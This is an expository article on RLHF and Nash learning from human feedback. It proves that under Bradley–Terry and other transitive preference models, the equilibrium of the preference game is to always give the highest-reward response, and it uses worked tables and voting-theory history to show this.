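# Bradley–Terry preferences and why the equilibrium of the preference game is the highest-reward response

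## Comparisons, rewards and the preference game

Developers train large language models partly on human comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), converts these judgements into a numerical reward for each response and then trains the model to produce responses with high rewards. Nash learning from human feedback, a newer method, does not need a reward. It sets two models against each other in a game, scores each by how often judges prefer its response to the other's, and looks for an equilibrium. The two methods can lead to different models. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical model usually used to compute the reward in RLHF, the game has a simple solution, which is to always give the response with the highest reward.

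### Preferences as probabilities

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks a language model how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer suggests an apology, an explanation and a new date. The rejected answer suggests telling the professor that the student was busy. Suppose we add a third response, a bare apology, and many people compare the three in pairs. Call the full apology a, the bare apology b and the excuse c. The numbers in the table are invented. Each cell gives the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers the row's response to the column's.

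| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| **b** | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **c** | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The preference probability P(y ≻ y') is the probability that a judge prefers response y to response y'. A judge has to choose one of the two, so P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1, and a response compared with itself gets 1/2. The probabilities pool all judges, so a value of 0.75 for a over b could mean either that three quarters of the judges always pick a over b or that every judge picks a three times in four.

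A policy π assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. A language model is a policy. It generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability π(y|x) of a response y to the prompt x is the product of its token probabilities. A policy may always give the same response to a prompt or choose randomly among several.

### From comparisons to a reward

A reward function attaches a number r(y) to each response. To get from rewards to preference probabilities one needs a link function F, an increasing function that turns a difference in reward into a probability:

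P(y ≻ y') = F(r(y) − r(y')).

The two probabilities for a pair must add up to 1, so F(−t) = 1 − F(t). Setting t = 0 gives F(0) = 1/2, so judges split evenly between responses of equal reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, the link F is the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The table above fits this model exactly, with rewards of about 2.20 for a, 1.10 for b and 0 for c. A difference of 1.10 gives a probability of 0.75, and a difference of 2.20 gives 0.90. Adding the same constant to all three rewards would not change these probabilities, because the formula uses only differences. If judges prefer a to b at odds of 3 to 1 and b to c at the same odds, the model requires odds of 9 to 1 for a over c.

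Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons, but Ernst Zermelo had already used it in 1929 to rank chess players. Zeng and colleagues set out one way to derive it. A judge perceives each response's reward with some random error and picks the response that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the errors are normally distributed, the cumulative normal distribution instead gives the probability of each choice from the difference in rewards.

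RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model to infer rewards from comparisons. The developer has a set of prompts, each with a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l, and looks for the reward function that makes these outcomes most likely by maximizing the average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to raise its expected reward, usually with a KL penalty for moving far from the starting model. A policy's expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards of its responses, so it cannot exceed the largest of those rewards. Without the penalty, the best policy therefore always gives the response with the highest reward, which in the example is a.

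### The game and its value

In the preference game two players each choose a policy, π and π', and a judge compares a response from one with a response from the other. Each player receives the probability that the judge prefers its response. For the first player this is the average of P(y ≻ y') over both policies' responses:

P(π ≻ π') = Σ π(y) π'(y') P(y ≻ y'), with the sum running over all pairs (y, y').

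Suppose that π gives a or b with equal probability and π' gives b or c with equal probability. The four possible pairings have preference probabilities 0.75, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.75, so the first player receives their average, 0.725, and the second receives 0.275. When there are many prompts, the payoff is also averaged over prompts. If the players can choose a separate distribution for each prompt, each prompt is a separate game, so it is enough to study a single prompt.

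The payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum, and any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other. The game is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same policies and have the same payoff rule. A player who copies the opponent's policy therefore receives exactly 1/2.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies at which neither player can raise its own payoff by switching alone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every constant-sum game with finitely many options where players may randomize, the highest payoff the first player can guarantee itself equals the lowest payoff the second player can hold it to. This payoff is called the value of the game. The value of the preference game is 1/2, because whichever policy one player chooses, the other could copy it, and both would then get 1/2. So the first player cannot guarantee itself more than 1/2, and the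 second cannot hold it below 1/2.

It follows that some policy π* satisfies P(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 against every policy π'. Such a policy is called a von Neumann winner. If both players use it, each receives 1/2, and neither can gain by switching, because the opponent would still receive at least 1/2. To check whether a policy is a von Neumann winner, it is enough to test it against each single response, because its payoff against a mixture is an average of its payoffs against the responses in that mixture.

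### Condorcet winners, dominant responses and cycles

In the table for the late assignment, judges prefer response a to every other response with probability above 1/2. A response with this property is called a Condorcet winner, and it is the unique von Neumann winner. Any policy that sometimes gives another response wins less than half the time against a player who always gives the Condorcet winner, so it can't be a von Neumann winner.

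Response a has a stronger property as well. Reading down each column of the table, the top entry is the largest: whether the opponent gives a, b or c, a player does best by giving a. This makes a a dominant response, one that does at least as well as every other response against every possible opponent. A Condorcet winner need not be dominant, as a table from Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, illustrates:

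| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y₁** | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| **y₂** | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| **y₃** | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| **y₄** | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Here a majority prefers y₄ to each of the other responses, so y₄ is the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium is for both players to give it. This makes y₄ the safe choice against an unknown opponent, but a player who knew that the opponent would always give y₁ would do slightly better with y₃ (0.54) than with y₄ (0.53).

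The same table contains a cycle in which different majorities prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃, and y₃ to y₁. Without y₄ there would be no Condorcet winner, and the game would resemble rock–paper–scissors. A player who always shows rock loses to an opponent who always shows paper, and the other two fixed choices can be beaten in the same way. Showing each with probability 1/3 wins exactly half the time against any opponent, if a tie counts as half a win. No single choice guarantees this, so players must randomize at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues prove that, as long as no two responses tie, the game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes exactly when there is a Condorcet winner.

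The mixture need not be even. Suppose P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = 0.6, P(y₂ ≻ y₃) = 0.7 and P(y₃ ≻ y₁) = 0.8. In equilibrium, y₁ has probability 1/3, y₂ has probability 1/2 and y₃ has probability 1/6. Each response's probability is proportional to the majority's excess over 1/2 in the comparison between the other two responses. Against y₁, the mixture's win probability is (1/3)(0.5) + (1/2)(0.4) + (1/6)(0.8) = 0.5, and it is also 0.5 against y₂ and y₃.

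Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every judge is consistent. According to Monjardet (2005), in *Social choice theory and the "Centre de Mathématique Sociale"*, Condorcet discovered such cycles in his work on voting. The simplest case needs only three voters. One ranks the options y₁, y₂, y₃, another ranks them y₂, y₃, y₁, and the third ranks them y₃, y₁, y₂. Each ranking is consistent, yet two of the three voters prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁.

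### Where the solution comes from

Voting theorists call the von Neumann winner a maximal lottery, and they described it decades before anyone applied it to language models. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, trace it to Germain Kreweras in 1965. Kreweras considered only which option won each pair, not the size of the majority, so in any cycle of three options his lottery gives each a probability of 1/3. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, arrived at the idea independently. He proposed using paired-comparison votes to find a lottery that society likes at least as much as every other lottery, and then drawing the winner from it. His version could also take the size of the majorities into account. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists later rediscovered the same rule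 or close variants.

Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule, within a broad class of rules that choose by lottery, to meet two consistency conditions. First, if two groups of voters would each accept a certain lottery, the merged group must accept it too. Second, adding near-copies of an option to the ballot must not change the other options' chances, and the option and its near-copies must share its former chance in the proportions the rule would give them on a ballot of their own.

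The name "von Neumann winner" comes from the machine learning paper *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), in which Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues studied programs that learn from repeated duels between two actions, such as two rankings of search results shown to a user. Earlier work had mostly assumed that a Condorcet winner existed. Dudík and colleagues thought this assumption too strong when the set of possible policies is large, and instead sought a randomized policy that beats or ties every other. Their payoffs run from −1 to +1, so the value of their game is 0 rather than the 1/2 used here, but the equilibria are the same. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), Wang, Liu and Jin applied the idea to reinforcement learning from comparisons. They kept ordinary reward maximization for preferences that come from a reward through a link function, and made the von Neumann winner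 the goal for all other preferences.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) brought the game to language models. Its method trains a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates P(y ≻ y'), and then searches for the equilibrium policy of the resulting game. The main argument for using a preference model instead of a single score per response is that such scores cannot express a cycle. If a higher score means a majority preference, the cycle above would need r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁), which is impossible. A population can have cyclic preferences even if each person's preferences are consistent, so the argument does not depend on whether individuals have cyclic preferences, which Tversky and others have long debated.

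Munos and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with three types of judge and three responses. Each type has one firm preference and is indifferent between the other two pairs. The three preferences form a cycle: y₂ over y₁, y₁ over y₃, and y₃ over y₂. If the judges who prefer y₂ over y₁ make up 30% of the population and the other two types 35% each, a Bradley–Terry reward is slightly higher for y₁, and a policy that maximizes it gives y₁ every time. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the other two, the policy switches entirely to y₂. The equilibrium of the game changes only slightly, because its probabilities vary smoothly with the population. In the first population, it gives y₁ and y₂ with probability 0.35 each and y₃ with probability 0.30. Munos and colleagues think this near-even mixture better reflects a divided population. That is a judgement about fairness,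 and someone who wants one dependable answer to each prompt could reasonably disagree. The reward maximizer's instability is harder to dismiss, because a small change in the mix of judges can completely change the model's answer.

No scalar reward can describe the preferences discussed so far. In the late-assignment example, by contrast, a reward reproduces every entry of the preference table, and the game and the reward both select response a. This agreement might hold for every reward and every link function, or it might be a coincidence of the three responses and the numbers chosen for the example.

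## Why the highest-reward response wins the game

The agreement in the late-assignment example holds more generally. Suppose that preference probabilities come from rewards through a link function, P(y ≻ y') = F(r(y) − r(y')), and that F is strictly increasing, so any rise in the reward difference raises the probability. Then the response with the highest reward is the best choice against every opponent, and at equilibrium both players always give it. The result covers both the logistic link of the Bradley–Terry model and the cumulative normal distribution, since both are strictly increasing.

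### The proof

Take one prompt with finitely many responses, and let y* be the response with the highest reward. Assume for now that no other response has the same reward as y*.

Start with an opponent who always gives the same response y'. A player who gives y wins, meaning that the judge prefers its response, with probability F(r(y) − r(y')). Since r(y') stays fixed, a higher r(y) means a larger difference and so a higher probability of winning. For two responses a and b with r(a) > r(b),

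F(r(a) − r(y')) > F(r(b) − r(y')).

This holds even if y' usually beats both of them. In the late-assignment example, the full apology usually beats both the bare apology and the excuse, but the bare apology has a higher reward than the excuse and beats the full apology 25% of the time, compared with 10% for the excuse.

Now let the opponent randomize according to a policy π'. The probability that y wins is then an average over the opponent's responses, weighted by how often the opponent gives each one:

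P(y ≻ π') = Σ π'(y') F(r(y) − r(y')).

This average is the Borda score of y against π'. Switching from b to a increases every term with a positive weight, so the sum increases. This step can fail if the preferences don't come from a reward. In the four-response table from the previous section, y₃ does better than y₄ against y₁ but worse against y₂, so which has the higher average depends on how often the opponent gives y₁ and y₂. When a reward and a strictly increasing link generate the table, every column ranks the responses in the same order, so any weighted average of the columns does too.

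The player may also randomize. The payoff of a policy π against π' is then the average of P(y ≻ π') over the responses y that π gives. This average cannot exceed its largest term, P(y* ≻ π'), and equals it only if π always gives y*. Always giving y* is therefore the unique best reply to every policy.

Always giving y*, the highest-reward response, is the only best reply to any policy. If both players do this, neither can gain by switching, so it is an equilibrium. No other equilibrium exists, because at an equilibrium each player's policy must be a best reply to the other's.

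Unpenalized RLHF selects the same policy because both problems rank responses by reward. Against a fixed opponent policy π', the player maximizes the average of g(r(y)), where g(s) = Σ π'(y') F(s − r(y')). Since g is strictly increasing, the response with the highest reward also has the highest g(r(y)). A different opponent changes g and therefore how often y* wins, but y* is still the best response. This result covers only the best policy. It does not imply that a randomizing policy with a higher expected reward always beats one with a lower expected reward, which matters when some policies are unavailable.

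### The theorem of Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues prove the result for the Bradley–Terry model, in the limit where any KL penalty vanishes. They show that if no two responses tie, a Condorcet winner exists, and the equilibrium policy of the game and the optimal RLHF policy both always give that response. Their proof also starts from dominance. The probability that y is preferred to y' is 1/(1 + e^(r(y') − r(y))), which grows with r(y), so the response with the highest reward does strictly better than any other against every y'.

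Liu and colleagues then prove uniqueness in a longer way. Any other response y does worse against y* than y* does against itself, so P(y ≻ y*) < 1/2. This makes y* a Condorcet winner, and they apply their general theorem that a Condorcet winner is the only equilibrium. A Condorcet winner is the only von Neumann winner, but this alone does not rule out an equilibrium in which the two players use different policies, π and π'. To rule it out, they show that π played against itself would then also be an equilibrium, as would π' played against itself. Both policies must therefore always give the Condorcet winner.

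The longer route also works when no reward exists, as in the four-response table. When a reward does exist, dominance is a stronger conclusion, because it makes y* the best choice against weak or predictable opponents as well as against one playing the equilibrium. The dominance proof also needs a weaker assumption about ties. It only rules out a tie for the highest reward, whereas the longer route assumes that no pair of responses splits the judges evenly, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that all rewards differ.

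### A worked example

Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0 for y₁, log 9 ≈ 2.20 for y₂ and log 2 ≈ 0.69 for y₃. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of one response being preferred to another are the ratio of their values of e^r, which are 1, 9 and 2. So judges prefer y₂ to y₁ at odds of 9 to 1, y₂ to y₃ at 9 to 2, and y₃ to y₁ at 2 to 1. Munos and colleagues point out that if players may use any policy, always giving y₂ is optimal for both reward and preference. They built the example to study restricted policies, but the unrestricted version is useful for checking the proof.

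Each row of the next table is an opponent, and the entries are a player's probabilities of winning with each of the three responses.

| Opponent's policy | Player gives y₁ | Player gives y₂ | Player gives y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| always y₁ | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.667 |
| always y₂ | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.182 |
| always y₃ | 0.333 | 0.818 | 0.500 |
| each response a third of the time | 0.311 | 0.739 | 0.449 |
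| y₁ 10% of the time, y₂ 90% | 0.140 | 0.540 | 0.230 |

The last two rows are weighted averages of the first three. For example, y₂ wins against the even mixture with probability (0.900 + 0.500 + 0.818)/3 = 0.739. In every row, y₂ has the highest win probability, y₃ the second highest and y₁ the lowest, which is the order of their rewards. Mixing responses does not help the player. A player who gives y₂ and y₃ half the time each wins against the even mixture with probability 0.594, midway between the entries for y₂ and y₃.

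The smallest number in each column is in the row for the opponent who always gives y₂, so that opponent is the hardest to play against. No policy wins more than half the time against it. The opponent in the last row gives y₁ only one time in ten, but a player who always gives y₂ wins 54% of the time against it.

### Tied responses and many prompts

Suppose we add a fourth response, y₄, which is y₂ slightly reworded and also has reward log 9. Judges split evenly between y₂ and y₄, and the two do equally well against any opponent. Every mixture of them is then a best reply to every policy, so any pair of such mixtures is an equilibrium. More generally, the von Neumann winners are exactly the policies that give only responses with the highest reward. These same policies are exactly the ones that maximize expected reward, so the game and unpenalized RLHF still have the same solutions. Neither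 determines how a policy should divide its probability among the tied responses, so two training runs could end with different mixtures and both be optimal. Ties further down the ranking make no difference, since no optimal policy gives those responses.

Liu and colleagues defend their no-tie assumption partly by noting that an odd number of judges cannot split evenly. This is true of any fixed panel, but it does not solve the underlying problem, because language models can phrase the same answer in many ways. An odd panel that compares two equally good paraphrases will still pick a winner, perhaps by one vote, and the equilibrium policy will then produce that paraphrase every time.

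If players can choose a separate distribution over responses for each prompt, then each prompt is a separate game, and at equilibrium the players give the highest-reward response to every prompt. Munos and colleagues assume that every prompt has positive probability. Otherwise the equilibrium would not determine the responses to prompts that never come up.

Since judges only compare responses to the same prompt, rewards for different prompts need not be on the same scale. The link function could also differ between prompts, for example because judges agree more about arithmetic than about poetry, as long as each link is strictly increasing. A real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, which restricts the available policies, so it may be unable to give the best response to every prompt.

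### Infinitely many responses

If a model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum response length, it can produce only finitely many responses, so one of them must have the highest reward. Without a length limit, there may be no highest reward. For example, suppose response n has reward 1 − 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rewards approach 1 but never reach it. A player can always do better against the same opponent by switching to a response with a high enough reward, so no policy has a best reply and the game has no equilibrium.

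A player can still come as close to one as it likes. Let the supremum of the rewards be the smallest number that none of them exceeds, here 1, and choose a response whose reward is within ε of it. No opponent's response can then lead by more than ε, so under the logistic link the chosen response wins with probability at least σ(−ε). The slope of the logistic function is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), which is at most 1/4, so

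σ(−ε) ≥ 1/2 − ε/4.

Response 25 in the example has reward 0.96, which is 0.04 below the supremum, so it wins at least 49% of the time against any opponent. Wang and colleagues measure how far a policy is from equilibrium by its duality gap, which is the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against it minus its own lowest win rate against any opponent. For a response within ε of the supremum, the opponent's win rate is at most 1/2 + ε/4 and the response's own is at least 1/2 − ε/4, so the gap is at most ε/2. The bound is also useful when the set of responses is finite but too large to search, because a developer who finds a response with nearly the highest reward has also found a nearly optimal strategy.

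This argument requires the rewards to have an upper limit. If each extra sentence in a response added 1 to its reward, an opponent could beat any policy with probability as close to 1 as it liked by giving a long enough response. Neither player could guarantee any positive probability of winning, so the game would have no value. This does not contradict von Neumann's theorem, which covers only games with finitely many options.

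### Link functions with flat stretches

If the link function is non-decreasing but not strictly increasing, y* still does at least as well as every other response against every opponent. Always giving y* is therefore still an equilibrium, but it may not be the only one.

Suppose judges cannot notice a reward difference of 0.1 or less and choose at random when the difference is that small. When it is larger, the probability that they prefer the higher-reward response is the logistic function of the difference minus 0.1. Let y*, a and z have rewards 1.00, 0.92 and 0.85. Each entry is the probability that judges prefer the row's response to the column's.

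| | y* | a | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y\*** | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| **a** | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| **z** | 0.488 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The judges can barely tell y* from z, and they cannot tell a from either. Response a wins half the time against each of the three responses, so it is a von Neumann winner even though its reward is lower than that of y*. Response z is not a von Neumann winner, because it loses to y* slightly more than half the time.

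The same reasoning works for any threshold δ such that judges choose at random when the difference in reward is below δ. A response within δ of the highest reward never trails another response by more than δ, so it wins at least half the time against any opponent. A response further below the top loses to y* more than half the time. The von Neumann winners are therefore all the policies that give only responses within δ of the highest reward, while reward maximization still selects only y*. The best reply now also depends on the opponent's policy. If the opponent gives only y* or a, then y* and a do equally well, but if it sometimes gives z, then y* is the only best reply.

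The Bradley–Terry model excludes thresholds of this kind because judges perceive rewards with random error, so even a tiny difference in reward changes some judgements. Whether real judges have a threshold is an empirical question. In practice, a very small reward difference has much the same effect as a threshold, since a response with a reward 0.01 below the highest has a win probability at most a quarter of a percentage point lower than the top response's against any opponent.

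If judges always choose the response with the higher reward, the link F is flat except at zero, with F(t) equal to 1 for every positive t and 0 for every negative t. Against an opponent who always gives a poor response, y* and the second-best response then both win every time, so both are best replies. The equilibrium is still unique because y* beats every other response with certainty. Uniqueness requires only that F(t) exceed 1/2 for every positive t. If F is also strictly increasing, y* is the only best reply to weaker opponents too.

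Wang and colleagues use the same all-or-nothing link to argue that comparisons can leave the optimal policy undetermined. Their claim is compatible with the one here because they study a wider class of problems, in which an action may have random consequences and the goal is the highest expected reward. The optimal policy in such problems can depend on the sizes of the rewards, but an all-or-nothing link gives information only about their order. When each policy simply chooses a response, the order is enough to determine which policy is best.

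### What the solution discards

The equilibrium depends only on which response has the highest reward. If the rewards in the worked example were 0, 0.02 and 0.01 instead of 0, log 9 and log 2, judges would prefer y₂ to y₁ 50.5% of the time instead of 90%. Both players would still always give y₂.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) illustrates the consequence with an example in which 51% of judges prefer response y₁ and 49% prefer y₂. An accurate Bradley–Terry reward is higher for y₁ by log(51/49), or about 0.04. Maximizing that reward without a penalty produces a model that always gives y₁, even though nearly half of the judges prefer y₂. The example is about RLHF, but the preference game gives the same result by the dominance argument.

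The equilibrium removes y₂ completely to avoid a very small loss. Suppose judges prefer y₁ to y₂ 51% of the time, and a policy matches them by giving y₁ 51% of the time and y₂ 49% of the time. Against an opponent who always gives y₁, this policy would win with probability 0.51 × 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.49 ≈ 0.495, about half a percentage point less than the 0.50 it would get by always giving y₁.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proposes a different goal, called preference matching, in which a response's probability is proportional to e^r. This gives a 51:49 split in the two-response case. In the worked example, it gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of 1/12, 3/4 and 1/6, and the resulting policy wins only about 41% of the time against an opponent who always gives y₂. The proposal is meant for prompts where the answer is a matter of personal opinion. That limit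 is sensible, because if a quarter of judges preferred a wrong answer to a sum, few users would want the model to give it a quarter of the time. The case for including the view of the 49% is much stronger on a contested political question. A developer who wants the model to reflect such a division has to change the objective, for example by adding a penalty, because the plain preference game with a strictly increasing link will not produce it.

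The result also limits an advantage that Munos and colleagues claim for the game, that its equilibrium changes only slightly when the population does. In their example with three types of judge, the equilibrium changes smoothly because the preferences form a cycle. Two responses can't form a cycle, so if opinion moves from 51:49 to 49:51, the equilibrium jumps from always giving y₁ to always giving y₂, as the reward maximizer does. A developer may not know which response most of the population prefers. If the population is split 51:49, a sample of 1,000 comparisons would show a majority for the less popular response about one time in four.

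## Which transitive preference models give the same result

The dominance proof in the previous section requires only that the probability of winning against a fixed response rises with the player's reward. This probability does not have to depend on the difference between the two rewards, so the game has the same solution under weaker assumptions than Bradley–Terry's.

Psychologists and economists have ordered models of paired comparisons by how strict they are. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) puts the Bradley–Terry model at the strict end and a model that only rules out cycles at the permissive end. Under Bradley–Terry, the preference game has three properties: the highest-reward response is dominant, there is a single equilibrium in which both players always give one response, and that response has the highest utility. A utility assigns each response y a number u(y) such that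 u(y) > u(y') whenever a majority prefers y to y'. A Bradley–Terry reward is a utility, but a utility need not determine how large each majority is.

As the assumptions weaken, dominance is lost first, then the utility, and finally the single equilibrium. Below, the number of responses is finite, and no other response ties with the best one unless ties are mentioned.

### Other links on a reward difference

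The normal link comes from a model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In the general form of that model,

P(y ≻ y') = Φ( (r(y) − r(y')) / s(y, y') ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s(y, y') is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. If s is the same for every pair, this is the normal link from the earlier sections, and y* is dominant.

If s varies between pairs, dominance can fail. Suppose response A is a joke that some judges love and others dislike, while B and C are plain answers. Their rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, and their errors are independent, with standard deviations of 2 for A and 0.5 for B and C. Judges then prefer A to B 54% of the time, A to C 69% and B to C 87%. A beats both B and C, but B does better than A against an opponent who always gives C, because opinions about the joke vary so much that its higher reward produces only small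 majorities.

### Two utilities instead of a difference

Some tables fit no link on a reward difference at all, even though one response is dominant. Here is an invented example.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| **b** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **c** | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| **d** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Judges prefer a to b more often than they prefer c to d. If each probability in the table were a strictly increasing function of the reward difference, r(a) − r(b) would be larger than r(c) − r(d). Adding r(b) − r(c) to both sides gives r(a) − r(c) > r(b) − r(d), so judges would prefer a to c more often than b to d. But in the table, they prefer a to c with probability 0.75 and b to d with probability 0.80.

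The table does fit a more general model called simple scalability, in which

P(y ≻ y') = F(u(y), u(y')),

and F increases in the first utility and decreases in the second. A player who switches to a response with a higher utility raises the first argument and leaves the second alone, so the probability of winning rises against every opponent. Each column of the table accordingly falls from top to bottom, and a is dominant. The rest of the proof from the previous section carries over word for word.

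He and Natenzon credit Tversky and Russo with showing in 1969 that, if no probability is 0 or 1, simple scalability is equivalent to a slightly stricter version of strong stochastic transitivity. Strong stochastic transitivity means that if judges prefer a to b and b to c, each with probability at least 1/2, then P(a ≻ c) is at least the larger of the two probabilities. The stricter version also requires P(a ≻ c) to exceed both probabilities whenever both are above 1/2. A developer can test the stricter condition on a table of preferences without estimating utilities.

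### Dominance from strong transitivity

The condition on the table is enough to prove dominance directly. Let y* be a response that wins at least half the time against every other response. Such a response exists because strong transitivity lets us rank the responses from best to worst, possibly with ties. Take any other response y and any response z that the opponent might give. There are two cases.

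- If P(y ≻ z) ≥ 1/2, then judges prefer y* to y and y to z, each with probability at least 1/2. By strong transitivity, P(y* ≻ z) is at least the larger of those two probabilities, and so at least P(y ≻ z).
- If P(y ≻ z) < 1/2, then P(y* ≻ z) is larger, because it is at least 1/2.

So y* does at least as well as y against every response z, and averaging over z shows that the same holds against opponents who randomize. If the stricter version of strong transitivity holds and no other response ties with y* for the top, every inequality is strict, so y* is the only best reply to any policy.

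The proof applies strong transitivity only to chains that begin with y*, and it uses only half of the condition, P(y* ≻ z) ≥ P(y ≻ z). It doesn't need the other half, P(y* ≻ z) ≥ P(y* ≻ y). A table can therefore violate strong transitivity and still have a dominant response. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from an experiment by John Clithero in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. Strong transitivity would require the last figure to be at least 84%. But KitKat is still the best reply to all three snacks, including fruit snacks, which it beats 61% of the time, compared with 58% for M&M's.

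Dominance fails when the comparison between y and z is the lopsided one. He and Natenzon describe an experiment by Lea and Ryan in which female túngara frogs chose between the calls of three males. The females chose B over A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in 69%. B beats both rivals, but A does better than B against C.

A response can be dominant even when the other responses form a cycle. If y* wins 90% of the time against each of three other responses, and those three beat one another in a cycle with majorities of 60%, then y* is the best reply to every response. So strong transitivity, though sufficient for dominance, is not necessary.

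### An equilibrium response that is not dominant

Suppose the student with the late assignment gets one of three suggestions. A is to speak to the professor in person, B is to send a well-written email, and C is to send the same email with the professor's name misspelt. Judges easily see that B is better than C, but they disagree about whether an email is better than a conversation. Let P(A ≻ B) = 0.6, P(B ≻ C) = 0.9 and P(A ≻ C) = 0.65.

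| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| **B** | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| **C** | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Strong stochastic transitivity fails because it requires P(A ≻ C) to be at least 0.9. Moderate stochastic transitivity holds because it only requires P(A ≻ C) to be at least 0.6, the smaller of P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C).

A is the Condorcet winner, and at equilibrium both players always give it. But B is the better reply to C, because it beats C 90% of the time, compared with 65% for A. A's win probability is 0.10 higher than B's against an opponent who gives A or B, and 0.25 lower against one who gives C. B is therefore the better reply to any opponent who gives C with probability above 2/7.

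This matters for evaluation because developers often rank models by their win rate against a fixed baseline. If the baseline always gave C, a model that always gave B would rank above one that always gave A, even though A beats B in a direct comparison. When a response is dominant, no choice of baseline can rank another response above it. Later sections discuss how the failure of dominance also affects training against imperfect opponents and fitting a Bradley–Terry reward.

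Pooled choices can violate strong transitivity even when each judge's own choices satisfy it. The numbers above arise, for example, if 50% of judges rank the responses A > B > C, 35% rank them B > C > A, 10% rank them A > C > B, and 5% rank them B > A > C.

Si is mainly concerned with this effect of pooling. A mixture of tastes could produce violations of strong transitivity, which economists often take as a sign that some pairs are hard to compare. Si finds that differences between people explain the violations well in the snack data and in a set of judgements about image similarity, without assuming that some pairs are harder to compare than others. The preference game has the same solution under either explanation, because its payoffs depend only on the pooled probabilities. But a developer cannot infer that a response is dominant just because each judge is consistent.

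### Moderate utility

He and Natenzon study a model that can produce the table above, the moderate utility model, which Henry Halff proposed in 1976. It divides the difference in utility by a distance between the two responses:

P(y ≻ y') = F( (u(y) − u(y')) / d(y, y') ).

Here F is a strictly increasing link function. The distance d is symmetric, is zero only between a response and itself, and satisfies the triangle inequality, so the direct distance from y to y'' is never longer than the distance through y'. A larger distance makes two responses harder to compare and moves the probability towards 1/2.

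For the table above, let the utilities of A, B and C be 3, 1 and 0. Let A be at distance 20 from each of the emails, and let the two emails be at distance 2.5 from each other. With the link F(t) = 1/2 + t, for t between −1/2 and 1/2, the formula gives

- P(A ≻ B) = 1/2 + 2/20 = 0.60,
- P(A ≻ C) = 1/2 + 3/20 = 0.65,
- P(B ≻ C) = 1/2 + 1/2.5 = 0.90.

A has by far the highest utility, but only small majorities of judges prefer it to the emails because it is so different from them. B is only slightly better than C, but the two are so similar that almost every judge notices which is better.

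He and Natenzon attribute a similar example to the statistician Leonard Savage. A child cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child at once prefers it to the first bicycle but still cannot choose between it and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child to prefer the bicycle with the bell to the pony. The moderate utility model does not require this, because the two bicycles are close together and the pony is far from both.

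Halff showed that the formula implies moderate transitivity. Suppose that u(a) ≥ u(b) ≥ u(c). The strength of preference for a over c is (u(a) − u(c))/d(a, c). By the triangle inequality this is at least

[(u(a) − u(b)) + (u(b) − u(c))] / [d(a, b) + d(b, c)].

This fraction is a weighted average of the strengths of preference for a over b and for b over c, with the distances as weights, so it is at least the smaller of the two. Since F is increasing, P(a ≻ c) is at least the smaller of P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ c).

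He and Natenzon's main theorem adds the converse, that every moderately transitive table fits the formula for some utility, distance and link. Their definition of moderate transitivity is slightly stricter than the one used here, because it requires P(a ≻ c) to exceed the smaller of P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ c) unless all three probabilities are equal. They note that no finite amount of data can distinguish the two definitions.

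Thurstone's general model is a special case, with s(y, y') as the distance, as long as no two responses have perfectly correlated errors. That is why the joke in the earlier example could be the equilibrium response without being dominant.

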